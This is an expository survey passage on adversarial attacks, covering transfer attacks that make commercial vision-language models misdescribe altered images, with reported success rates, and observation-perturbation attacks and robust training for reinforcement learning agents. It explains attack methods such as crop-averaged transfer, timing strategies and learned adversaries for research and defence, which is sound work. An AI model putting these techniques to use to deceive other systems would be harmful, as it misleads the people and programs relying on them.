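Attacks on closed commercial models usually rely on transfer. The attacker uses open vision networks to find a small change that makes one picture's internal representation resemble another's. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, an attack of this kind that compares random crops of the two pictures. Later studies that used it as a baseline include *DarkLLM* (2026), *SGHA-Attack* (2026) and *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues,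 2026). The table shows how often M-Attack succeeded in each.

| Model | Study | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* | over 90 |
| GPT-4o | *DarkLLM* | 65 |
| GPT-5-mini | *DarkLLM* | 34 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | *DarkLLM* | 42 |
| Claude-3.5 | *SGHA-Attack* | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Zhao and colleagues | 40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zhao and colleagues | 40 |
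| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Zhao and colleagues | 85 |

Using an improved version of the attack, Zhao and colleagues reached success rates of 61 per cent on GPT-6.1 Sol, 60 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and 97 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The most recent commercial models still misdescribe altered images, often in the way the attacker chose.

The improvement rests on the same principle as the turtle. Zhao and colleagues noticed that two crops of a picture give almost unrelated gradients unless they overlap by more than 80 per cent. In a vision transformer, a slight shift of the picture changes the content of every patch. Averaging over K crops lowers the variance of the gradient from σ² to at most

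σ²/K + (K − 1)ρσ²/K,

where ρ is the average correlation between the crops' errors. With ten crops and no correlation, a tenth of the variance remains. What survives the averaging is the part of the change that works across many views, and that part apparently also transfers better to a closed model.

The exact percentages are much less certain than the general finding. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o differs by at least 25 points between two studies, possibly because *DarkLLM* seems to have built the attack on one open network instead of several. The rates of 7 per cent on Claude-3.5 and 85 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5 also come from different studies, so they do not show that newer models are easier to fool. No one outside the companies can say why Claude Sonnet 5.5 fails more often than GPT-6 Astra. The cause could be the vision network, its training or the way the service resizes images.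 *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), whose tests include GPT-5.4, finds that plain transfer works less well on closed models than on open ones.

An attacker with full access to a model can succeed with much smaller changes. Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, perturbed images given to Gemma-3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, using L-infinity budgets of 0.002 to 0.005 and 100 images for each setting. The models' descriptions stayed close to the originals at the lower end of that range and deteriorated towards the upper end. The smallest budgets are less than one step between pixel values in an 8-bit image file, so an attacker could not save those exact changes in such a file.

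### Evidence of harm in use

There is very little evidence that adversarial examples have harmed anyone. Researchers staged the misread signs and the drone crashes, and Wang and colleagues discuss missed signs and sudden braking only as potential hazards. The tests on vision-language models cover only the captions, and a wrong caption does no damage until a person or program acts on it.

This leaves the number of real attacks unknown, and it may not be zero. Studies like these test equipment rather than investigate accidents, and an investigator could easily mistake stickers designed to look like graffiti for the real thing. Attacks on road signs may well be rare, though, since covering or removing a sign, as Serban and colleagues suggested, is easier and also works on human drivers.

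Published success rates probably exaggerate the danger, because a team that proposes an attack also chooses where to test it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports consistent success in real driving conditions against one commercial system. In its original paper, the 2022 attack fooled a production car of an undisclosed model, but it fooled none of the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested. They also learned that earlier teams had tried each attack on a commercial car only once. Even recent physical tests can differ greatly from road conditions. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) used A4 printouts much smaller than real traffic signs, and the attack's success rate fell with distance.

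The bias could be the opposite for companies, which have little reason to publish failures of their own products. Wang and colleagues reported the two successful attacks to the maker of the affected car and, under an agreement with the companies, kept the model's name secret, so its owners can't tell from the study whether their car is the one that missed the stop signs.

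## Reinforcement learning agents with perturbed observations

An agent that plays a video game from screen images chooses its action much as a classifier chooses its label, so the same attacks should work on it. Three groups tested this in 2017 by altering the images the agent received without changing the game itself. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attacker: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself.

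### The first attacks on game-playing agents

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents trained to play four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, which estimates the value of each action and takes the highest-valued one, or with TRPO or A3C, which learn the probability of taking each action. Each agent's input was the last four screens in greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values between 0 and 1.

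FGSM raises the loss on the correct label, but a game provides no correct label for an action. Huang and colleagues assumed that a well-trained agent's preferred action was correct and used it as the label. DQN outputs only its top action, which usually stays the same under a tiny change to the input, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. For the attack only, they converted DQN's action values into probabilities, which have a useful gradient.

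Perturbations with an L-infinity budget of 0.001 often cut an agent's score by half or more. This budget lets each pixel change by at most about a quarter of one grey level, so the result shows extreme brittleness, but an attacker could make such small changes only by altering the numbers inside the program.

Large changes to a few pixels did even more damage. Huang and colleagues limited the sum of all the changes (the L1 norm) to 0.001 × 28,224, or about 28, which is enough to turn 28 pixel values from black to white. In one Pong example, the attack added a false ball below the real one.

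They also tested transfer from one agent to another. The attacks weakened somewhat when the two agents had learned with the same algorithm from different random starting points, and more when the algorithms differed. In most games the attacks still reduced the score considerably, especially when larger perturbations were allowed. The L1 attacks transferred between algorithms almost without loss for most combinations of game and algorithm. Transfer is less expected here than between classifiers, because each agent gathers its own training data by playing, and two agents may meet different situations. Later researchers looked for sensitive directions that such agents share.

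Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared FGSM with random noise on an A3C agent for Pong. The agent's input was a screen of 42 by 42 pixels, or 1,764 values. Noise that brightened each pixel by a random amount of up to 0.02 hardly affected the score, but noise of up to 0.05 did severe harm. FGSM was effective at 0.001, which is 50 times smaller. That ratio is close to √1,764 = 42, the advantage an attacker has over random noise near a flat decision boundary, although noise that only brightens pixels doesn't quite fit this rule's assumptions.

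They also mapped the actions the agent took as they perturbed a single screen along the FGSM direction and a random one. The map was fragmented, with different actions at neighbouring points, even after they merged buttons that have the same effect. Part of this fragmentation may be an artefact of sampling, because A3C picks its actions at random from its probabilities and each point shows the most common of only seven draws. Where the top actions had similar probabilities, the map would look fragmented even if those probabilities changed smoothly.

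### Harm measured in return

An error rate counts every wrong label equally, but some wrong actions can reduce an agent's return far more than others. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each step along a 100-step path, so its undiscounted return is 100. After 20 steps, the path runs beside a cliff. An attacker alters the next observation, and the robot turns left instead of going straight and falls, ending the episode with a return of 20.

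A second attacker alters 50 observations on open ground, where a step to the left earns as much as a step forward and leads to an equally good place. The robot takes 50 different actions and still collects 100. Only the first attack does harm, although the second looks about ten times as strong when measured by the share of actions changed (50 of 100 against 1 of 21). This is because the action values differ beside the cliff, where going straight on is worth 80 and turning left is worth nothing, but are equal on open ground.

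The example leaves out planning. A sidestep that is harmless now could put the robot on a path closer to the cliff, where a later change to its observations can make it go over the edge.

### Choosing the moment

An attacker who can either alter or leave each observation in an episode of L steps has 2^L possible timings. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote down the full problem of choosing both the moments and the changes so as to minimise the return, found it too hard to solve, and used a simple rule instead. For an agent with action probabilities π(a|s), they calculated

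c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s),

where the maximum and minimum run over the actions, and attacked only when c(s) exceeded a threshold. With three actions, probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give c = 0.01, so the attacker waits. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 give c = 0.96, so the attacker strikes, aiming for the action that the agent likes least. In Pong, c rises as the ball approaches the paddle.

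Lin and colleagues tested the rule on A3C and DQN agents in five Atari games, using the method of Carlini and Wagner with an L-infinity limit of 0.007, a little under two grey levels. On average, attacking 25 per cent of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

The rule measures the agent's confidence, which is only a proxy for how much the choice matters. An agent may strongly prefer one action when nothing depends on it, or be unsure beside a cliff that it rarely encountered in training. Kos and Song instead attacked when the agent's estimate of its future reward was high. In Pong, this was much more effective than altering every tenth frame, although the two methods altered a similar number of frames per episode (about 120 and 125). They also found that computing a new change every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between did as much harm as computing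 a new one for every frame. Consecutive frames are nearly the same, so a change that is harmful on one probably stays harmful on the next few.

Lin and colleagues also tried to steer agents to a chosen state. They trained a network to predict future screens from a sequence of actions. The attacker sampled 2,000 sequences, picked the 400 with predicted outcomes closest to the target, and used these to guide further rounds of sampling. It then altered the screen to make the agent take the first action of the best sequence, and planned again from the resulting state. For targets up to about 40 steps ahead, the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three of the five games. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the predictions less accurate. The targets were states that random play had reached, so the experiment doesn't show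 that an attacker could bring about a particular disaster.

### The state-adversarial MDP

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models these attacks as a state-adversarial MDP. This is an ordinary MDP with an added set B(s) for each state s, containing the states the adversary can show the agent when the true state is s. The agent draws its action from π(a|ŝ), where ŝ is the state it is shown, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state s. For a car's GPS reading, B(s) might contain every position within ten metres of the true one. The adversary can then make the car steer based on a wrong position, but it can't directly change where the car is.

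For a fixed policy π, the lowest expected return V(s) that an adversary can force from state s satisfies

V(s) = min Σ_a π(a|ŝ) Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ],

where the minimum runs over every ŝ in B(s). The term γV(s′) makes the adversary plan, since it weighs an immediate loss against the chance to do more harm later.

This is the equation of an ordinary MDP with the adversary as the decision-maker. Because the agent's policy is fixed, the agent is part of the adversary's environment. The adversary observes the true state, its action is the observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. By the standard results for MDPs, a strongest adversary exists and doesn't need to act at random. In a small problem, one can compute it by applying the equation repeatedly until the values converge. In a large problem, an attacker can train it by reinforcement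 learning, which requires running the agent and seeing its rewards, but not access to its weights or gradients.

### Why there may be no best policy

The agent's problem is harder. An ordinary MDP has a stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) that is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues gave a three-state example in which no such policy exists under attack. The states form a ring, and in each one the agent can stay or move on to the next. It earns 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and γ is 0.99. (The transitions printed in the paper contain small errors, but its calculated returns fit this version.) The adversary may show the agent any state in place of the true one. The table gives the return from each starting state under the strongest attack.

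| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move on with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an attack, the policy in the top row earns 100 from every state. The adversary defeats it by showing state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3. The other policies don't depend on the observation, so the adversary can't affect them. To match the 100 that "always stay" earns from states 2 and 3, a policy must stay whatever it observes. Such a policy earns nothing from state 1, where tossing a coin earns 50. So no stationary policy is best from all three states under attack.

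This depends on requiring one policy to give the best return from every starting state. If the starting state or its probability distribution is known, a finite problem like this does have a best stationary policy. An agent with memory that can see its rewards could do even better by staying once, moving on if it earns nothing, and then staying for good. It would earn 99 from state 1 and 100 from the other two, whatever the adversary showed it.

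Zhang and colleagues also proved that the loss from the strongest attack is at most

2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · R_max · D,

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute size and D is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted change of observation can cause. They measure this change by total variation distance, the greatest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. If the policy's output doesn't change, D is 0 and the attack costs nothing.

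As a numerical guarantee, the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of D is about 19,800, while the return can't exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if no permitted change moves the probabilities by more than about 0.005. It also covers only the difference between a policy's returns with and without an attack, so it can't distinguish a good policy from a bad one whose probabilities don't change under attack.

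### Training agents to respond smoothly

Based on this bound, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training objective for the largest change in the policy's output over B(s). For a robot controller, the penalty is the squared change in the average action, scaled by the randomness of the actions. The method is unrelated to randomised smoothing because it adds no noise to the input. It again requires searching for the largest change, which they did with either noisy gradient steps or a method that calculates an upper limit on the change. Training against an upper limit also yields proofs that some actions cannot change.

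For DQN, the penalty applies when any permitted observation brings another action's value within a small margin of the original top action's value. The table shows average scores on three Atari games, first without an attack and then under ten-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 1/255. The smoothed agents used the upper-limit method.

| Game | Ordinary DQN | DQN trained on attacked frames | Smoothed DQN |
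|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 10.1 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 / 0.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,126 / 9 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

In Pong, the attack lowers the agent's score from a perfect 21 to −21, the lowest possible, and smoothing removes the effect completely. Zhang and colleagues proved that no change within the allowed size would alter any of the smoothed agent's actions in the Pong games they ran, which also guaranteed its score in those games. In Road Runner, a fourth game, the proof covered only 47.5 per cent of actions, though the smoothed agent still scored about 44,700 under attack.

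Training on attacked frames, as one would with a classifier, gave no protection in these games, and it did even worse on simulated robots. An ordinary controller for Hopper, a one-legged robot, scored 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest one. When the researchers attacked half of the training steps, the controller scored 174 without an attack, and when they attacked every step it scored 6. The agent may learn so little because it falls over whenever it is attacked and so never experiences walking well, whereas a classifier under adversarial training still sees every image with its correct label.

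Smoothing can improve an agent's score even when there is no attack. On Humanoid, a simulated person whose observations have 376 values, it raised the score from 5,271 to 6,624 without an attack and from 884 to 6,074 with one.

### Learned adversaries

In 2021, Zhang, Chen and colleagues put the theory of the strongest adversary into practice in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They used reinforcement learning to train a second network to choose the change to each observation, and reduced any change that exceeded the budget so that it fit. The table compares this learned adversary with simpler attacks on ordinary controllers for four simulated robots. It shows the controllers' average scores, so lower scores mean stronger attacks.

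| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest change in action | Lowest estimated action value | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

An adversary that learns to plan over the whole episode does the most harm. Pushing the robot towards actions with low estimated value does less, and changing the action as much as possible does less still. The older attacks brought the Ant and HalfCheetah almost to a halt, while the learned adversary made them run backwards.

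Zhang and colleagues also built a small grid world without a neural network. The agent had a table with the best action for every cell, and the adversary could repeatedly drive it into a trap by showing it a neighbouring cell in place of the true one. A policy with eight memory states, computed for this adversary, almost eliminated the harm. High-dimensional input, overlapping features and overfitting cannot explain this brittleness, because the example has none of them. An agent can be fragile because its best policy relies on knowing exactly where it is. The failures on Atari need a different explanation, because changing pixels by a quarter of a grey level cannot hide anything important about the game.

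To train more robust agents, they alternated between training the adversary against a fixed agent and training the agent against a fixed adversary. They also gave some agents an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier observations. For each method, they trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. The next table gives that agent's score without an attack and its lowest average score under six kinds of attack.

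| Robot | Ordinary | Smoothed | Alternating, with memory | Alternating, with memory and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

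Combining the alternating method with an LSTM and smoothing gave the highest score under attack on every robot, though on Walker2d its lead of 20 points is far smaller than the variation between episodes. Smoothing matters most for Ant, which has 111 values in each observation, compared with 11 for Hopper and 17 for the other two. On Hopper, no amount of smoothing alone matched the alternating method, and a very strong smoothing penalty reduced the score without an attack to 1,436. Memory alone didn't help, as an ordinary agent with an LSTM scored −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah under attack.

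### Does robustness have to cost performance?

The combined method lost about 6 per cent of the ordinary score on Ant and about 14 per cent on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Other robust training has lowered the ordinary score much more. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary training with training against the strongest adversary on the same four robots.

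| Robot | Ordinary training: no attack | Ordinary training: worst attack | Robust training: no attack | Robust training: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Robust training lowered the ordinary score by roughly a third on Hopper and by more than half on the other three robots. Li and colleagues measure robustness by the share of its own ordinary score that an agent loses under attack. The robust Ant loses only 3.4 per cent, but this measure can mislead, because a robot that never moves would lose nothing. The score under attack is more informative, and robust training raised it on all four robots.

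Li and colleagues argue that this conflict comes from training and is not inherent in most tasks. Suppose B(s) contains only states with the same best action as s. A policy that is optimal without an attack can then take that action at every permitted observation, so it remains optimal under attack. The three-state ring doesn't meet this condition, because its adversary can replace a state where the agent should move on with one where it should stay.

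Whether the condition holds depends on how the change affects what an observation means. A change of 0.001 per pixel leaves the Pong ball where it was. The L1 attack that drew a false ball had the same total budget, but its picture might also mislead a person, and an agent that went for the false ball would not obviously be misreading the screen. A norm doesn't measure this difference. For robots, the condition probably holds only approximately, since a slightly different posture usually requires a slightly different force. The fixed budgets in the robot experiments don't guarantee that the condition holds.

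Even when the ideal policy exists, training may not reach it. Gradient training stops wherever a small change to the policy brings no improvement, and Li and colleagues argue that the strongest adversary creates many more such points. In their example with two states and two actions, robust training can stop at a robust policy whose advantage over the worst possible policy is less than half the ordinary policy's. Their method, BARPO, varies the adversary's strength during training, and they report that it consistently outperforms plain robust training. Yang and colleagues also blamed training methods for the conflict between accuracy and robustness in image classifiers. The 2021 scores partly support the argument, since the combined method gave up far less ordinary performance.

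In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), Ezgi Korkmaz concludes that ordinary agents cope better than adversarially trained ones with natural changes to the screen, such as different brightness or a slight rotation. Adversarial training also made image classifiers worse at handling fog and low contrast. Training an agent to resist perturbations within a norm budget may therefore make it generalise less well to changes it is more likely to meet.

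Korkmaz also reports that adversarially trained agents estimate the values of non-optimal actions inaccurately. The smoothing penalty for DQN could cause this. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9.99, and the penalty requires a margin of 0.1. Training then pushes the two estimates apart until the gap is ten times its true size. The agent still takes the right action, so the error doesn't affect its score, but anyone who used the values to judge how much worse the other action is would overestimate the difference.

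### How far to trust the scores

The 2021 and 2025 studies used the same four robots and the same budgets on normalised sensor readings (0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d, and 0.15 for Ant and HalfCheetah). This makes their results easier to compare, but each score under attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case score, as it is for classifiers. For example, the ordinary Ant controller that Li and colleagues trained scored −1,398 against a learned adversary of the 2021 type and −3,107 against a newer attack.

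Reported scores under attack can also rise from one study to the next. In 2020, a smoothed Walker2d agent averaged 4,486.6 without an attack and 2,076 under the strongest attack tried. The 2021 study lists almost certainly the same agent, with an average of 4,487 and the same spread between episodes, but its lowest score under attack is 2,908, even though the newer set of attacks included the learned adversary. One of the older attacks reduced the agent's score to 2,168 in 2020 but only to 3,808 in 2021. An attack's settings can evidently matter as much as its design, so a gap of several hundred points between two robust agents may reflect how thoroughly someone searched for a strong attack more than a difference between the agents.

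## Sensitive directions shared between states, games and training methods

Kos and Song could reuse one change on the next nine frames of Pong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2022) tested whether a change computed on one screen would also work throughout another episode, in a different Atari game, or on an agent trained in a different way.

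### A definition by lost return

A direction could count as sensitive if a small move along it changes the agent's action while a random move of the same length does not. Korkmaz rejected this definition because the new action may be as good as the old one, and used the return R instead. A vector v is a high-sensitivity direction for a policy if, for some ε,

E[ R with every observation shifted by εv ] ≪ E[ R ],

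while a shift of the same length in a random direction leaves the expected return about the same. How much lower the return has to be is a matter of judgement.

Such directions can arise in a linear agent that scores each action a by w_a·s and takes the action with the highest score. Suppose the weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and in some important group of states the best action outscores every other by between 0.5 and 0.9. Shifting the observation by 1 along w_b raises the score of action b by 1 without changing the other scores, so the agent takes b in all of those states. If b gives no reward in many of them, the return falls sharply. With 28,224 input values, a random shift of length 1 changes each score by only about 0.006, so the agent still takes the same actions. Korkmaz proves a more general version, in which the weight vectors need not be exactly perpendicular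 or equal in length.

### One direction, six games

The agents were double DQNs, a version of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate action values. Korkmaz picked a random state from a random episode and searched for the smallest change to it that altered the agent's action. Korkmaz then scaled this change to a fixed L2 length and added it to every screen of another episode. Gaussian noise of that length hardly affects the score, but the paper does not give the length. For comparison, a second attack computed a new direction for every screen.

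Korkmaz used two searches, Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net. Both penalise the squared L2 norm of the change, and elastic-net also penalises the L1 norm. Altering one pixel by 1 and altering a hundred pixels by 0.1 both give an L2 norm of 1, but the L1 norms are 1 and 10, so the elastic-net search tends to change a few pixels a lot.

The impact of an attack is

(Score_max − Score_set) / (Score_max − Score_min),

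where Score_max is the agent's score without an attack, Score_set its score under the attack, and Score_min its score when it takes the worst action in every state. In Pong, where scores run from 21 to −21, an attack that brings a perfect agent down to 0 has an impact of 0.5. The table gives averages over ten episodes. In each pair, the elastic-net figure comes first and the Carlini–Wagner figure second.

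| Game | Gaussian noise | New direction on every screen | One direction, same game | One direction, from another game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.08 | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.02 |
| Road Runner | 0.03 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.92 |
| James Bond | 0.04 | 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.61 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.30 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.05 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.04 |
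| Time Pilot | 0.03 | 0.82 / 0.33 | 0.52 / 0.23 | 0.31 / 0.02 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.97 |

Elastic-net directions from another game had an impact of 0.31 to 0.99, far above noise. Carlini–Wagner directions from another game did great harm in Road Runner and Pong and some in James Bond, but did no more harm than noise in Bank Heist, Crazy Climber and Time Pilot. Whether two games appear to share a sensitive direction therefore depends heavily on the method used to find it. Some standard errors are also fairly large, such as 0.12 for the elastic-net impact of 0.31 in Time Pilot.

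Gaussian noise is a better control for the Carlini–Wagner search than for the elastic-net search. The noise is spread over every pixel, whereas an elastic-net change of the same length may alter a few pixels by a large amount. Such changes might disrupt an agent even if their pixels were chosen at random. Huang and colleagues also found that their attacks on a few pixels transferred best between algorithms. A better control would keep the elastic-net change but move its pixels elsewhere, as Elsayed and colleagues did when they turned their changes upside down before showing them to people. Until someone runs that control, the Carlini–Wagner results in Road Runner and Pong are the best evidence that the direction itself transfers.

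Korkmaz also tested every pair of the six games with the elastic-net search. In half of the games, a direction from some other game did at least as much harm as one from the game itself.

### Many actions replaced by one

In James Bond, a single fixed direction had an impact of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for a new elastic-net direction on every screen. The fixed direction kept pushing the agent towards the same action, number 12, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear the obstacles. The changing directions led to a different wrong action each time, and the agent mostly survived. In Crazy Climber, the fixed direction left the agent stuck in a place where almost any other action would have freed it.

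To measure this, Korkmaz recorded the action the agent took on each altered screen and the action it would have taken on the unaltered one. Among the steps where the two differed, these are the shares that went to one action:

- Crazy Climber, 71 per cent
- Bank Heist, 38 per cent
- James Bond, 35 per cent
- Time Pilot, 19 per cent

In Road Runner, 28 per cent of the changes were to the two actions that move the player left. The game has 18 actions, so an even spread over the 17 alternatives would give those two about 12 per cent.

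Korkmaz takes these shifts as evidence of a non-robust feature. Korkmaz argues that if a fixed change makes the agent switch to the same action in many different states, the change has probably added a pattern that leads the policy to choose that action. The lack of such a shift would prove little, because the same feature might lead to different actions in different states.

The inference leaves out half of the original definition, which also requires a non-robust feature to predict the correct label on unaltered images. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training new networks on the altered images. The action shifts show that the policy responds to a pattern, but not that the pattern occurs on real game screens or that using it helps the agent score. In the linear example, w_b pushes the agent towards b in every state, but the proof does not require w_b to resemble anything in the game.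 Nakkiran's adversarial examples also pushed a network towards a chosen label, yet new networks learned almost nothing from them.

To run an equivalent experiment on agents, researchers would label altered screens with the actions that the change triggers, train a new agent to imitate those labels, and test whether it scores better than chance on unaltered screens. Korkmaz's paper does not include this experiment.

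### One perturbation for most photographs

Classifiers have similar weaknesses. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) searched for a single perturbation that changes a network's label for most photographs. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that does, then brings the total back within the size limit. It repeats its passes through the set until the perturbation fools enough of the images.

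The perturbations were computed from 10,000 training images and changed each pixel value by at most 10 grey levels. They changed the labels of 78 to 94 per cent of 50,000 new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. When a perturbation made for one of the six networks was applied to another, it changed 39 to 74 per cent of the labels. The networks gave most of the altered images one of a few dominant labels, much as Korkmaz's agents drifted towards one action.

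Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain this by the shape of the decision boundary. They computed the smallest adversarial change for many images and found that these vectors lie mostly in a low-dimensional subspace. A random vector from the span of the 100 main directions fooled 38 per cent of new images, compared with 10 per cent for a random vector of the same length from the whole space. But they also found five nearly perpendicular perturbations for one network. A network can thus have many harmful directions, and a change that harms two agents need not be in the direction to which either is most sensitive.

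*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) tested whether universal perturbations work by changing useful features. It repeated the random-label experiment on ten groups of ImageNet classes, using one fixed perturbation per target class. Networks trained on the perturbed images classified 23.2 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 74.5 per cent when each image had its own perturbation and about 10 per cent for guessing. Accuracy fell to 34.3 per cent when each perturbation had to work on 16 images and to 19.1 per cent with 256. The fixed perturbations also transferred less well to other networks than those made for individual images.

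These results cast some doubt on Korkmaz's interpretation. In classifiers, a change that works on many inputs carries less information about the class than one made for a single input, even though people can sometimes recognise patterns in it. A direction that works in every state may therefore reflect the network's decision boundary more than useful patterns on the screen. The comparison is not exact, because Korkmaz computed each direction from a single state rather than fitting it to many.

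### Agents trained to resist

Korkmaz also tried the directions from ordinary agents on agents trained with the smoothing penalty of Zhang and colleagues. The table gives the impact of the directions on these agents.

| Game | Gaussian noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Bank Heist | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

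The directions in the last column, which were so harmful in Road Runner and Pong, came from Crazy Climber. Korkmaz concludes that smoothed and ordinary agents share exactly the same sensitive directions and have learned similar non-robust features.

The smoothed agents may instead have failed because the changes were larger than those they were trained to resist. Zhang and colleagues had trained them against changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, and a fixed L2 length allows much larger changes to single pixels. Tekgul and Marchal (2021) tested smoothed agents at several L-infinity limits in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. The Pong agent kept its perfect score of 21 under all five attacks at 0.01, but at 0.02 its average score fell to between −14.6 and −21. The Freeway agent lost almost nothing at 0.02 and about 30 per cent of its score at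 0.05. A smoothed agent can evidently fail soon after the changes exceed those used in its training, whether or not it shares any features with an ordinary agent.

### Is the environment the cause?

Korkmaz concludes that the sensitive directions are independent of the state, the game, the training algorithm and the network's design, and that they come from non-robust features in the training environments. The experiments varied some of these four factors much more than others.

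One possible cause of the shared directions is the way programs prepare the screens, which stayed the same in these experiments. Atari agents usually receive screens in the same small greyscale format, as did all of Tekgul and Marchal's agents and those in *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), which compared four training algorithms. A harmful change can carry over from one game to another only if both agents receive their screens in similar formats. If the directions disappeared when one of the agents used colour or a different resolution, the games would be unlikely to be the only cause.

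Network design is a stronger alternative explanation for the shared directions. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) found that convolutional networks are sensitive to Fourier patterns, regular waves of light and dark, and used them to build universal perturbations without access to the target's weights. Korkmaz compared four kinds of agent, but only in Pong, and the differences between them were small. Two of the four learned from prioritised replay, which changes how often the agent revisits past experiences but not the design of its network. Two had a duelling network, which estimates the value of the state and the advantage of each action separately. One direction had an impact of 1.0 on all four, and one from another game had an impact of at least 0.97. Pong agents fail so completely under almost every attack that this comparison could hardly have revealed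 a difference.

Untrained networks also have nearby adversarial examples, as *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) confirmed in experiments, so networks can be fragile without learning from an environment. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk and Zoph, 2017) reports that the error rate under attack grows with the size of the perturbation by the same kind of power law on photographs, on random data and in networks trained with shuffled labels, which leave no useful feature to learn. Neither result shows that two such networks would share sensitive directions, and Korkmaz's account has to explain that sharing. One could compute a direction from an untrained network and add it to the screens of a trained agent. If it did as much harm as a direction from another game, the games would not be needed to explain the transfer.

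Every agent in Korkmaz's study was trained with some form of double DQN. The training algorithm may well matter, since Huang and colleagues thought that agents trained with TRPO and A3C were more resistant than those trained with DQN. Tekgul and Marchal attacked agents trained with DQN and with two methods that learn a policy directly, PPO and A2C, in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. They recorded one episode, computed a fixed perturbation from its important states and added it to later episodes. At a budget of 0.004, about one grey level, their best fixed perturbation cut the return by more than half for every agent and game, while random noise had little effect.

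This supports the claim that states within a game share sensitive directions, for three quite different algorithms. But Tekgul and Marchal made each perturbation for the agent they attacked and did not apply it to another game. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes a related attack called CopyCAT, which prepares one fixed mask for each action the attacker might want.

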